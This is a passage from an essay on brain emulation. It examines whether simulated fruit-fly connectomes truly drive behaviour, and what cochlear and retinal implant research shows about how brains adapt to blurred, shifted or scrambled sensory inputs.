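An obvious control is to shuffle the connectome while keeping Eon's body, controllers and hand-set mappings the same. If the simulated fly still found the banana, the real wiring would not be needed for that behavior. Eon's technical post reports no such test. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

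A group led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error, to train a translator between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's leg muscles. The Transmitter reports that the fly walked. We can therefore learn very little about a simulated brain from whether its body walks if the interface between them was trained.

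Training the connectome itself raises a similar problem, because a trained network no longer shows what the original wiring would have done. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller with the structure of the fly's connectome, trained by reinforcement learning to move a fly body. This controller needed less training than controllers with other structures, which suggests the wiring is a useful starting point.

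Such advantages can also depend on which networks the real wiring is compared with. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), the apparent benefit of real wiring changed substantially once the random networks kept each neuron's number of connections and a difference in starting conditions was removed. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome and break trained circuit models* (2026), models of the fly's internal compass with heavily shuffled wiring learned to hold a heading over short runs as well as models with real wiring. The trained models were also fragile, and changing every weight by 1% in the worse direction raised the median error from 3 to 21 degrees.

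### Maps that include the nerve cord

Two newer maps remove one of Eon's main limitations by following neurons from the brain through the neck into the nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (June 2026) covers a female fly, and *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) covers a male.

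The female map has about 1,320 descending neurons and 1,850 that run up to the brain. Its 800 motor neurons and 15,600 sensory neurons link the nervous system to the rest of the body. These four groups make up about an eighth of the neurons in the map, whereas a human brain has roughly one connecting fibre for every 15,000 neurons. The fly's interface is still small enough for experts to identify most of its cell types. The researchers matched motor neurons to muscles in the legs, wings, neck and proboscis, and sensory neurons to organs throughout the body.

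The map also shows why the missing nerve cord mattered. The strongest influences on the motor neurons of a body part generally come from sensors in the same part. These local loops control much of the fly's behavior, and the brain regions for learning and navigation influence them only weakly. Rachel Wilson of Harvard, one of the project's leaders, compares the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

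These maps only partly solve the interface problem. They end where the nerves were cut, so researchers must rely on earlier anatomical work to match motor neurons to muscles. Only 18% of the synapses in the female map have an identified neuron on both sides. Neither map records how strongly a muscle contracts when its motor neuron fires.

The male map's release in September 2026 prompted many home-made demonstrations, including flies that supposedly played the video games Doom and Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code behind several of them and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most show no complete loop from sensation to movement, and that in those with a trained controller the connectome is "beside the point." The Beat Saber fly had learned only one track and hardly used its visual input.

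*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a more complete attempt. A webcam feeds the visual neurons of the whole male connectome, and the motor neurons drive a small walking machine, whose motion sensors feed back into the fly's senses of balance and leg position. The simulation runs about 1.5 times faster than real time on a consumer graphics card, so computing power is no obstacle for a fly model this simple. But the model sends the machine only a left speed and a right speed, and the machine's linkages produce the steps.

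### A shuffled fly that got lost

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the shuffling test that Eon had not reported. They simulated the female map with the same neuron settings as Shiu and colleagues and connected it to NeuroMechFly, without training any part of the system. The simulated fly had to find 32 sources of odour in nine arenas with walls. It reached 95% of them with the real wiring, but only 18% with shuffled wiring that kept each neuron's number of connections.

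This looks like strong evidence that the real wiring can navigate, but it depends on how the interface worked. The researchers had written a steering rule that compares the odour on the two sides of the fly. In outline,

$$\text{turn to the left}\propto V\,(c_{\text{left}}-c_{\text{right}}),$$

where $c$ is the strength of the odour on each side. The network supplied only $V$, a single number for how attractive the odour is. It came from the output of the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells. If $V$ is positive, the rule itself steers the fly towards the odour.

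Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this system in *The cyborg fly* and then fixed $V$ at +1. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| Brain model | Minnick and colleagues | Rebuilt by Muñoz Arias | Rebuilt, with $V$ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| No brain, random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 | |

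The rebuilt fly did worse than the original but showed the same pattern. Once $V$ was fixed, the shuffled and damaged flies navigated as well as the intact one. With the steering rule switched off, the intact fly did no better than a random walk. Minnick and colleagues had also found that fixing $V$ restored performance in a smaller arena, and they acknowledge that their results do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

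A shuffled connectome is a useful control, but it tests only the signals that pass through the interface. Here the real wiring produced one correct value, and a hand-written rule did the navigating. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, a 2026 study of such comparisons, also concludes that outperforming rewired networks is not sufficient evidence on its own, because the choice of settings can change the result. A more convincing test of an emulation would also hold each interface signal constant in turn, and compare the activity inside the model with recordings from real flies, as the Carboncopies Foundation recommends.

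### What the wiring can do by itself

Muñoz Arias also ran both new maps in simulated bodies and labelled every hand-built part. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis in every run. Pushing a leg joint made the motor neurons resist the movement. This reflex occurred in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors, so an emulation may not need an exact copy of the original muscles to reproduce reflexes.

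The simulated fly could not hold itself upright, walk on six legs or stay stable in the air without an engineered controller for each. Muñoz Arias suggests this may be because synapse counts are poor estimates of synapse strength, because the model lacks chemical signals and most direct electrical connections between neurons, or because the simulated body moves differently from a real one.

The simulated escape circuit fails because the map does not record electrical connections. A large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's jump by signalling to the motor neurons for the jumping muscles. It makes only 13 chemical synapses onto them, and most of the signal passes through electrical junctions. Minnick and colleagues had to add a connection equivalent to at least 104 synapses on each side before the motor neuron responded.

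In a living fly, the neuron DNa02 turns the body towards its own side by shortening the steps of the legs there. When the steering tests activated DNa02 in a silent model, there was no ongoing leg activity to reduce, so it excited those legs instead and turned the fly the wrong way. The related neuron DNa01 turned the fly correctly from both sides once the sensory neurons were active. Engineers who tested an emulation's fibres one at a time in a silent brain could therefore set some of the controls backwards.

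### Deliberate wiring errors

A few experiments introduced errors like those an interface builder might make. When Muñoz Arias swapped the tuning of the leg's position sensors, the reflex reversed, so the motors added to a push instead of resisting it. Such a reversal can make a stabilising circuit destabilising, though correcting it takes very little information.

In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied errors on the output side. They simulated the leg circuits of two male flies and measured whether opposing muscles, such as those that bend and straighten a joint, alternated. Many randomly rewired networks produced a stronger rhythm than the real ones, but none made opposing muscles alternate as well as the real ones did. A rhythm alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right wiring.

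The researchers then swapped inputs between motor neurons. Swaps among neurons that serve the same muscle group left 81% to 96% of the coordination intact, while swaps between opposing groups made opposing muscles pull at the same time. In one of the flies, moving 14% of the input between opposing groups cut the coordination score to about half, and moving 27% brought it below zero. The type of error mattered much more than the number of swapped connections. An interface whose errors are mostly between close neighbours with the same function might therefore preserve most of the coordination, but it could lose much of it if neighbouring fibres control opposing muscles.

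Removing neurons had a similarly uneven effect. When Minnick and colleagues removed a random 20% of neurons, their fly still reached an average of 2.5 of 3 odour sources. When they removed only the 1% with the most synapses, its legs almost stopped moving, so it reached none. They also replayed the leg commands from successful runs without sensory feedback, starting the fly at a slightly different angle. It reached only 2% of the sources, so even good motor commands fail without feedback.

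None of these experiments scrambled a whole sensory nerve fibre by fibre. The models also could not have recovered from the errors, because their synapses stayed fixed during the tests.

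## What cochlear and retinal implants deliver to the brain

Unlike the simulated flies, people with implants can learn to use an imperfect connection. A cochlear implant replaces the part of the ear that turns sound into nerve signals, and a retinal implant does the same for part of the eye. Both deliver far less information than the parts they replace, yet many users can understand speech or read with them. Supporters of emulation take this as a sign that brains cope well with faulty inputs. But an implant's main fault is having too few channels, while an emulation's might be that signals arrive on the wrong fibres.

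### From sound to electric pulses

Sound makes a membrane inside the cochlea vibrate. The membrane gets wider and more flexible along its length, so each frequency shakes one stretch the most. About 3,500 hair cells turn the vibration into nerve signals, and some 30,000 fibres carry these to the brain. Neighbouring fibres carry nearly the same signal, so normal hearing has only 50 to 100 independent channels, according to *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface*.

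In most people with severe deafness, the hair cells have died but many of the fibres survive. A cochlear implant stimulates those fibres directly:

1. A microphone behind the ear picks up the sound.
2. Filters split the sound into frequency bands, usually one for each electrode.
3. A processor extracts the envelope of each band, which is the slow rise and fall of its strength. It does this by removing the negative half of the wave and smoothing the rest.
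4. The processor compresses the envelope into the narrow range of currents that the user can hear comfortably.
5. The compressed envelopes set the size of brief electric pulses on 12 to 22 electrodes, which a surgeon has threaded into the cochlea. The bands with high frequencies go to the electrodes near the entrance, and those with low frequencies go to the electrodes further in.

Compression is necessary because a painfully loud sound has about a million times the pressure of the faintest audible one, while the strongest comfortable current is often only three to ten times the weakest audible one. A common rule is

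$$I = T + (C-T)\,\frac{\log(1+\rho e)}{\log(1+\rho)},$$

where $e$ is the envelope on a scale from 0 to 1, $T$ is the weakest audible current, $C$ is the strongest comfortable one, and $\rho$ sets the amount of compression. If $\rho$ is 500, an envelope at a hundredth of its maximum still gets 29% of the available range.

Someone has to measure $T$ and $C$ for every electrode. *Speech recognition in noise* (Friesen, Shannon and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure for one type of implant. The user counted short bursts of pulses, and $T$ was the level at which the count was always right. The experimenter then raised the current to the loudest level the user found acceptable, which was $C$. With 22 electrodes, this gives 44 settings. Doing the same for an emulated person's 30,000 fibres, at five minutes each, would take 2,500 hours, so builders would have to share settings among many fibres.

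The current spreads through the fluid in the cochlea, so each electrode also excites its neighbours' fibres. Even without overlap, each of 22 electrodes would stimulate about 1,400 fibres. In *Altered temporal and spectral patterns produced by cochlear implants*, Shannon, Zeng and Wygonski (1996) describe the resulting nerve activity as highly unnatural, but report that users' sense of timing is relatively normal. This is good news for emulation, because hearing can work even when the spikes on each fibre are quite unlike those from a healthy ear.

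### Why a few channels are enough for speech

The first clinical cochlear implants had a single channel, and users could not understand speech through it. According to *Neural Prosthetics*, the channel did convey rhythm and loudness, which helped deaf people recognise everyday sounds and read lips.

Speech becomes intelligible with only a few additional channels. In *Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues* (1995), Shannon, Zeng and colleagues simulated implants for eight people with normal hearing. They split recorded speech into one to four frequency bands, extracted each band's envelope, and used it to control the loudness of a hissing noise in the same band. This removed all frequency detail within each band. After 8 to 10 hours of training, the listeners needed only three bands to recognise about 90% of the words in simple sentences.

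The resonant frequencies of the mouth and throat can differ by as little as 100 to 200 hertz between vowels, but a band in such an experiment can be a thousand hertz wide. Dorman, Loizou and Rainey (1997), in *Speech intelligibility as a function of the number of channels of stimulation*, suggest that listeners tell vowels apart by comparing the levels of neighbouring bands. With four bands, the vowel in "hid" makes the lowest band much stronger than the second. The difference is smaller for "head", and the second band is slightly stronger for "had". A listener can therefore estimate a frequency that lies between two channels, but only if the right channels are next to each other.

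Dorman and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of the four bands. The envelope of the lowest band controlled the noise in the highest, and so on, while the timing and length of each vowel stayed the same.

| Vowel test | Normal order | Reversed order | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 vowels, one speaker | 76% | 35% | 13% |
| 13 synthetic vowels | 54% | 26% | 8% |
| 11 vowels, nine speakers | 58% | 19% | 9% |

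Even this one-bit error cut the scores by half or more. The listeners practiced only briefly, so the experiment measured the immediate damage rather than how well people could adapt. They may already have learned a little. They still scored three times better than guessing on the synthetic vowels, which all had the same length and pitch and so gave no timing clues.

*Speech recognition with altered spectral distribution of envelope cues* (Shannon, Zeng and Wygonski, 1996) describes another experiment with four bands. Making neighbouring bands overlap, as they do when current spreads in an implant, reduced recognition only when the overlap was very broad. Moving the envelopes to the wrong frequencies reduced it sharply.

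### How many channels users can use

For a long time, extra electrodes in cochlear implants seemed to bring little benefit. Friesen and colleagues tested 19 implant users and 5 people with normal hearing who listened to simulations. To reduce the number of channels, they sent several frequency bands to the same electrode. Implant users stopped improving on vowels and consonants at about seven electrodes, and on words and sentences at seven to ten. The people with normal hearing kept improving up to 20 channels.

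The users had no time to practise with fewer electrodes, which should have favoured the 20 that some of them used every day. Yet users recognised vowels and consonants just as well with seven. So the plateau was probably real, at least for the implants of that time.

Overlap between electrodes is the usual explanation. In the simulations reported in *Word Recognition and Frequency Selectivity in Cochlear Implant Simulation* (Cucis, Berger-Vachon and colleagues, 2021), more overlap lowered word recognition, while the number of channels selected made no difference. Speech itself may also set a limit. *The Factor Analysis of Speech* finds only six to eight independent sources of information in speech envelopes, so narrower bands mostly duplicate the information in neighbouring bands.

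With newer implants, speech understanding can keep improving beyond eight channels. In *Speech recognition as a function of the number of channels in perimodiolar electrode recipients*, Berg, Noble and colleagues (2019) tested 30 adults whose electrodes curve close around the core of the cochlea, where the nerve cells are. They understood speech in quiet better with 16 channels than with 8, and extra channels helped most when the electrodes were closest to the core. In *Speech recognition as a function of the number of channels for pediatric cochlear implant recipients*, Gifford, Sunderhaus and colleagues report that ten children with similar electrodes improved up to 12 electrodes with one way of coding sound and up to 22 with another. The old limit of eight therefore seems to have come largely from the connection between electrode and nerve rather than from the brain.

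### Speech, noise and music

Users vary widely in how well they understand speech. In quiet, the 19 people in the 2001 study recognised an average of 45% of single words and 80% of the words in sentences, but individual scores ranged from 12% to 82% for single words and from 34% to 100% for sentences. The type of implant did not explain the differences. The worst performers gained nothing from more than about four electrodes, and they even misheard features of speech that depend mostly on timing, which two channels are normally enough to convey.

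Understanding speech in background noise is much harder. Even the best cochlear implant users needed speech to be 5 to 10 decibels stronger relative to the noise than people with normal hearing did, or three to ten times as much power. *The effects of electrical field spatial spread and some cognitive factors* reports that some users do about as well in noise as people with moderate hearing loss, while others cannot understand half of what they hear even in quiet.

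*The Number of Spectral Channels Required for Speech Recognition* (Shannon, Fu and Galvin, 2004) pooled experiments on people with normal hearing to estimate how many channels each task needs.

| Task | Channels for half correct | Channels for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences in quiet | 3 to 4 | 6 |
| Simple sentences in noise | 5 to 6 | more than 10 |
| Familiar tunes without their rhythm | 7 to 8 | more than 15 |
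| A tune played over another tune | more than 32 | about 48 |

Implant users at the time effectively had four to eight channels, which explains why they could follow a conversation in a quiet room but struggled at a party and often got little from music. Even at 48 channels, listeners said the music sounded poor. *Simulating speech processing with cochlear implants* notes that users also have trouble hearing emotion in a voice.

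For an emulation, these results suggest that a very crude ear would allow conversation, but enjoying a concert would take a much better one.

### Why the retina is harder

An electrode in the cochlea can drive a thousand fibres at once because those fibres normally carry similar signals. The retina's output fibres, however, come from around twenty types of cell, and a cell that responds to brightening can sit next to one that responds to dimming. A retinal electrode activates both together, which rarely happens in natural sight.

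The early retinal implant Argus II had some mis-wiring as well as too few channels. Its 60 electrodes lay on the inner surface of the retina, where fibres from distant cells pass on their way to the optic nerve. The current excited these fibres too, so users could see light in places that did not match the electrode. Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025) say in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* that this distorted the map of the retina. The best reported acuity with Argus II was about 20/1,260, meaning that the user had to be 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight can see at 1,260 feet.

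PRIMA, a newer implant, avoids much of this by stimulating an earlier stage of the retina. It is for people with advanced macular degeneration, a disease that kills the light-sensitive cells in the centre of the retina but leaves most of the retina's other cells alive. A camera on a pair of glasses captures the scene, and a projector shines it into the eye as near-infrared light. A chip 2 millimetres wide, placed where the dead cells were, has 378 pixels that turn the light into current. The current stimulates bipolar cells, which normally pass signals from the light-sensitive cells to the output cells. The surviving circuits can then do part of their normal processing before the signal reaches the optic nerve.

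The image falls on the retina in its natural layout, and the retina's own wiring routes the signals to the right fibres, so nobody has to match pixels to fibres. An emulation that included its retinas would have the same advantage.

Surgeons implanted PRIMA in 38 people with an average age of 79, and 32 were available for testing after a year. Of these, 26 (81%) could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. The average gain was about 25 letters, or five lines, and the best was 59. Most of the 32 used the device at home to read letters, numbers or words. But their questionnaire scores for how much poor vision affected their daily lives did not change. The operation caused 26 serious complications, which affected 19 people and mostly cleared up within two months.

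Much of the gain came from magnification. Without zoom, average acuity through the implant was 20/417, almost exactly the limit set by its pixel size. People could join the trial only if their sight was 20/320 or worse. The glasses can magnify up to twelvefold, and some participants read print as small as 20/42. The implant also contributed, because 30 of the 32 participants could see something in the centre of their vision, where the disease had left a blind spot. Holz and colleagues also cite an average gain of only about 12 letters for magnifiers and implanted telescopes. Still, the trial had no control group, so it cannot show exactly how much the implant added.

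Participants' average gain with the glasses rose from 16 letters at six months to 24.5 at a year. In October, the manufacturer, Science Corp. (2026), announced an average gain of 29 letters after three years. That figure covers only 18 of the original 38 people, and those who benefited most may have been more likely to return for tests. Practice could explain much of the improvement, either because the brain changed how it processed the signals or because users got better at handling the zoom.

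### Too few channels or the wrong order

The difference between an implant's fault and an emulation's can be written in two lines. Let $s_j$ be the signal that fibre $j$ should carry, and $r_i$ the signal that fibre $i$ actually gets:

$$\text{implant: } r_i=\sum_j b_{ij}\,s_j \qquad\qquad \text{mis-wired emulation: } r_i=s_{\pi(i)}$$

The weights $b_{ij}$ are large only when $i$ and $j$ are close together, so an implant gives each fibre a blurred average of its neighbourhood. A mis-wired emulation gives each fibre a perfectly sharp signal that belongs to another fibre, chosen by the reshuffling $\pi$. Take eight neighbouring fibres and a sound that mostly excites the middle ones:

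| Fibre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct signal | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Four channels in order | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight channels, shuffled | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The second row has lost detail, but its peak is still in about the right place. The third row keeps all the detail but looks like three separate sounds. Success with implants is therefore good evidence that brains can use blurred signals, but much weaker evidence that they can sort out shuffled ones. Most cochlear implants put frequencies somewhat out of place, but they shift the whole map and keep its order.

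Emulation builders could give up fine detail to reduce the number of misplaced signals. Suppose each of the 30,000 hearing fibres might be up to five places from its true position. Builders could divide the fibres into 100 groups of 300 and give every fibre in a group the same signal. Only about 1% of fibres would end up in the wrong group, all of them near a boundary. Software has no current spread, so the groups would not overlap, and the emulation would have about as many independent channels as a healthy ear. For the eye, builders would also have to separate the cells that respond to brightening from those that respond to dimming. An electrode can't do this, but software can if the scan shows which type each fibre is.

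Grouping would not help if the nerve were completely shuffled, because the fibres in each group would connect to places all over the brain's frequency map, and every part of the map would receive a mixture of all the bands. The emulated person would hear the rhythm and loudness of speech but few of the words, much like users of the first single-channel implants.

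## How far implant users adapt to misplaced frequencies

A cochlear implant sends most sounds to nerve fibres that used to carry higher notes. New users often say voices sound like chipmunks or Mickey Mouse, but many can follow a conversation within months. Hundreds of thousands of people now have this mismatch, and their experience is the largest body of evidence on how human brains cope with misplaced signals.

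### The size of the error

The cochlea is about 35 millimetres long, and most electrode arrays stop short of the fibres at its deep end, which are tuned to the lowest frequencies. The processor still has to deliver the low frequencies of speech, so it sends them to the deepest electrode, where the fibres are tuned to higher frequencies.

Greenwood's formula gives the natural frequency of each place:

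$$f = 165.4\,(10^{2.1x}-0.88)\ \text{Hz},$$

where $x$ is the distance from the deep end as a fraction of the cochlea's length. At $x = 0.4$, $f$ is about 1,000 Hz. If the electrode for that frequency sits 3 millimetres too shallow, $x$ rises to $0.4 + 3/35 \approx 0.486$ and $f$ to about 1,590 Hz, two-thirds of an octave higher.

| Sound | Place it reaches after a 3 mm shift | After a 6.5 mm shift |
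|---|---|---|
| 250 Hz | 450 Hz (0.9 octaves higher) | 830 Hz (1.7 octaves) |
| 1,000 Hz | 1,590 Hz (0.7 octaves) | 2,670 Hz (1.4 octaves) |
| 4,000 Hz | 6,130 Hz (0.6 octaves) | 10,030 Hz (1.3 octaves) |

Low notes shift further than high ones, so the error also narrows the intervals between notes. All these figures are approximate because the formula describes the hair cells, while electrodes mostly excite nerve cells in the core of the cochlea, which have a slightly different frequency map.

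An emulation's builders could reach every fibre, so their errors would come from misidentifying fibres, not from short electrodes. If 30,000 fibres are spread evenly along the cochlea, a map that is off by 100 fibres raises a 1,000 Hz tone by about a third of a semitone. A 3-millimetre error equals about 2,600 fibres.

### Learning to understand shifted speech

Rosen, Faulkner and Wilkinson (1999), in *Adaptation by normal listeners to upward spectral shifts of speech*, simulated a four-channel implant for people with normal hearing. The listeners recognised 64% of the words in sentences when every frequency was in its proper place, but only 1% when the simulation shifted the frequencies by the equivalent of 6.5 millimetres along the cochlea. They then practised for nine 20-minute sessions, listening to connected speech through the shifted simulation and repeating it back. Afterwards they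 recognised 30% of the words, and their scores for single vowels and consonants also improved.

So three hours of practice recovered almost half of the loss caused by the shift. Some of the gain could have come from getting used to four-channel speech in general, but a similar experiment suggests otherwise. In *Auditory Training with Spectrally Shifted Speech*, Fu, Nogaki and Galvin (2005) trained people for five days on shifted speech with eight channels. Practice on particular vowels improved their recognition of shifted vowels but not of unshifted ones, so they had learned something about the shift itself.

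Smaller shifts are easier to adapt to. Dorman and Ketten (2003), in *Adaptation by a Cochlear-Implant Patient to Upward Shifts in the Frequency Representation*, gave one implant user a week of experience with each of two shifts. After a week with a 3.2-millimetre shift, the user did almost as well as before. After a week with a 6.8-millimetre shift, scores had recovered on tests that depend on the rise and fall of loudness, but were still poor for vowels and sentences, which depend more on frequency.

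The longest experiment of this kind lasted three months. Fu, Shannon and Galvin asked three experienced implant users to wear a shifted map all day, every day, with no special training. The shift was an octave for two users and about two-thirds of an octave for the third. *A Model of Incomplete Adaptation to a Severely Shifted Frequency-to-Electrode Mapping* (Sagi, Fu and colleagues, 2009) later analysed how well the men told nine vowels apart.

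| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | two-thirds of an octave | one octave | one octave |
| Old map, before | 71% | 87% | 69% |
| New map, first week | 51% | 60% | 44% |
| New map, rest of the first month | 54% | 65% | 62% |
| New map, last four weeks | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Old map, restored | 68% | 87% | 76% |
| Predicted score if fully adapted to the new map | 67% | 69% | 67% |

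The predicted scores matter because the new map spread the vowels differently along the electrodes, which would have made some of them harder to tell apart even for a perfectly adapted user. Judged against these predictions, user C adapted almost completely, while user A closed only about a third of the gap that remained after the first week. User B seems to have come close to his predicted score, but the model underestimated his score with the old map by nine points, so it may also have underestimated how well he could do with the new one.

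Sagi and colleagues treat each vowel as a point on a plane, because a vowel's two main resonant frequencies each correspond to a position along the electrodes. The listener hears a point $s$ with some sensory noise $\varepsilon$, and chooses the vowel $v$ whose expected position is nearest:

$$\text{answer}=\arg\min_v\,\bigl\lVert (s+\varepsilon)-(c_v+b+\eta)\bigr\rVert.$$

Here $c_v$ is the vowel's true average position on the current map, $b$ is a constant error in the listener's expectations, and $\eta$ is random uncertainty about them. Complete adaptation would bring both $b$ and $\eta$ close to zero.

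Users B and C removed most of the constant error within a week, although the shift was as large as 3.6 millimetres. User A still had an error of about 0.6 millimetres after three months. The uncertainty lasted much longer. For the second resonance, it was below 0.2 millimetres with the old map and still 0.5 to 1.2 millimetres at the end of the experiment, compared with a spacing of only 0.75 millimetres between neighbouring electrodes. The men had mostly learned how far the vowels had moved, but they could not place the vowels reliably enough to avoid confusing them.

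When the experimenters restored the old map, the men's scores recovered at once. Sagi and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people spent six weeks wearing moulds that changed the shape of their outer ears. They learned to locate sounds with the moulds in, and could still do so as soon as they took the moulds out. Learning a new map therefore doesn't seem to erase the old one. If engineers found a wiring error in an emulation months later, they could correct it without forcing the person to start again.

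### Whether the pitch itself moves

An implant user who understands shifted speech may have come to hear it at its old pitch, or may only have learned that a certain squeaky sound is the vowel in "heed." Users who still have some natural hearing can help to separate these possibilities, because they can compare the pitch of an electrode with that of an ordinary tone.

Some implant users have a short "hybrid" implant, which reaches only about 10 millimetres into the cochlea and leaves the low-frequency region intact. Its deepest electrode stimulates fibres that should produce a pitch of 2,800 to 4,700 Hz, but the processor assigns much lower frequencies to it. In five users tested over two to five years, the pitch heard from this electrode fell in three, by more than two octaves in two of them. Their understanding of speech stayed the same or improved slightly.

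Reiss, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Plasticity in Human Pitch Perception Induced by Tonotopically Mismatched Electro-Acoustic Stimulation*, found that perceived pitch shifted by up to three octaves, generally in the direction that reduced the mismatch. When the frequencies assigned to the electrodes changed, the pitch shift reversed direction in some users. This is good evidence that the frequency assignment caused the shift, because reprogramming the processor would not reverse a shift caused by gradual loss of nerve fibres.

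Reiss and colleagues conclude that the adult hearing system can impose order on "disordered arrays of inputs," but that wording overstates what their result means for an emulation. The inputs were in the wrong place but still in order along the cochlea. There were only six electrodes, and the users' natural hearing gave them a constant reference for what each sound should be like.

Results were less encouraging for full-length implants, where most of 37 users with some hearing in the other ear did not show the helpful kind of change. For some, the pitch of each electrode stayed the same, while for others the pitches of several electrodes fell until they were all about as low as that of the deepest one. Plasticity can evidently make an ordered set of pitches less distinct, although the effect on speech in these users was weak and could have been due to chance.

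Dorman, Natale and colleagues (2022), in *Upward Shifts in the Internal Representation of Frequency Can Persist*, studied five women with an implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other. Their implants delivered speech one to two octaves too high. The researchers played a man's voice through each woman's implant, then altered the same recording in her normal ear until she said the two matched. After an average of nearly three years with the implant, all five still needed a higher voice for a match, and four needed higher resonances, like those of a smaller person.

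One of the women described her implant as sounding clear, rich and normal. Yet the match she rated 9.8 out of 10 was a blurred, metallic voice, 80 Hz higher than the original, with most of its intonation removed. Dorman and colleagues suggest that a voice may feel normal once it's familiar. If an emulated person said that everything sounded fine, that would therefore be weak evidence that the wiring was correct, and engineers would need comparisons or objective tests.

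Some circuits seem not to adapt at all. To locate a sound, the brainstem compares its arrival time at the two ears, using neurons that receive fibres from matching places in both cochleas. Bernstein, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Interaural Place-of-Stimulation Mismatch Estimates Using CT Scans and Binaural Perception*, tested whether this circuit adapts in 19 people with two implants and 23 with one implant and a working ear. For each electrode, they looked for the electrode or tone in the other ear that let the person detect timing differences best. They also used X-ray scans to find where the electrodes lay.

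In people with one implant, an electrode assigned to 300 Hz was on average 166 degrees, nearly half a turn of the cochlea's spiral, from the matching place in the other ear. An electrode's best partner was still the same physical place in the other ear, even after at least six months of implant use. Pitch matches disagreed with the scans, which might reflect plasticity or a bias in the method. It makes sense that a person can learn a new label for a sound even if a circuit that compares two particular fibres keeps comparing the same two.

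### Maps fitted to each ear

Clinicians can reduce the mismatch by scanning the ear after surgery and giving each electrode a frequency closer to the natural one for its position. But if the deepest electrode sits at 700 Hz, a perfectly matched map would leave out all lower frequencies, including much of the information in vowels. The matched map might still be the better choice if users adapted poorly to misplaced frequencies.

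Lambriks, van Hoof and colleagues (2023), in *Imaging-based frequency mapping for cochlear implants*, tested this in 14 new users. Each person received two processors, one with the standard map and one with a map based on a scan, and did not know which was which. For three months, starting on the day the implant was switched on, they wore one processor or the other each day according to a random schedule. Testing new users avoided a problem with earlier trials, whose participants had often spent years getting used to the standard map.

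As a group, the participants did better with the standard map on every measure, and only two of the 14 preferred the matched one. Putting sounds in their natural places therefore matters less than one might expect, at least when doing so also changes how much of the speech range each electrode covers. The trial can't separate the effects of these two changes. The matched map was also a compromise, because the researchers required at least two channels below 1,000 Hz and four below 2,000 Hz.

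Other trials have had different results. *Refined anatomy-based fitting reduces interaural place mismatch and improves speech outcomes* (Kurz, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised, double-blind trial in which matched maps helped new users understand speech in noise. It also cites several trials that found no difference, particularly in experienced users who might already have adapted.

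Their own trial involved nine people, each with two implants at different depths. The researchers left the map for the preferred ear unchanged and adjusted the other so that the same sound reached similar places on both sides. The average mismatch between the ears fell from 34 to 6 degrees, and speech understanding in quiet rose from 77.5% to 83.1%. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the implants. But the result fits the finding that the brainstem does not correct a mismatch between the ears. Kurz and colleagues note that people can still use timing to tell left from right with a mismatch of up to about 3 millimetres, but beyond that the two ears' signals increasingly fail to merge into one sound.

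The effect on speech of a frequency error within one ear seems to fade with time, as it should if users adapt. *Longitudinal Correlation of Frequency-to-Place Mismatch and Postoperative Speech Perception Outcomes* (2026) reports that a larger mismatch was associated with poorer recognition of consonants and single syllables, and that this association was strongest three months after activation. Lambriks and colleagues cite another group in which the association was present at six months but gone at twelve.

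Some apparent failures to adapt may be due to the implant's poor signals. *Abnormal Pitch Perception Produced by Cochlear Implant Stimulation* reports that the smallest pitch difference users could detect was at least 24 times larger with electric stimulation than with sound, and argues that this poor discrimination limits users more than the frequency map does. An emulation with sharp signals might adapt better than any implant user, but nobody has been able to test this.

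### Reversed and scrambled frequencies

A shifted map keeps low notes below high ones, so reversing that order is a harder test of adaptation. In 1972 Barry Blesser published an experiment in which pairs of people talked to each other through equipment that flipped the spectrum of speech around 1,600 Hz, so that 600 Hz became 2,600 Hz and vice versa. The flip preserved rhythm and most changes in loudness. The speech was almost impossible to understand at first, but with practice most pairs could converse, though they still had trouble identifying individual speech sounds.

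Conversation offers many clues besides the sounds, so later experimenters tested what people learn. In *Adaptation to spectrally-rotated speech* (2013), Green, Rosen and colleagues gave four adults six hours of training. The adults got better at understanding spectrally rotated sentences from new speakers, but not significantly better at identifying vowels or consonants. In *A proposed mechanism for rapid adaptation to spectrally distorted speech* (2015), Azadpour and Balaban had pairs of people practise for five hours.

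The two research groups disagree about the explanation. Green and colleagues think their listeners had begun to adapt to the altered frequencies. Azadpour and Balaban found no sign that listeners had learned to undo the reversal or formed new categories for the reversed sounds. They concluded that listeners had learned to rely on the features that the reversal damaged least and to guess the rest from context, as people do in a noisy room.

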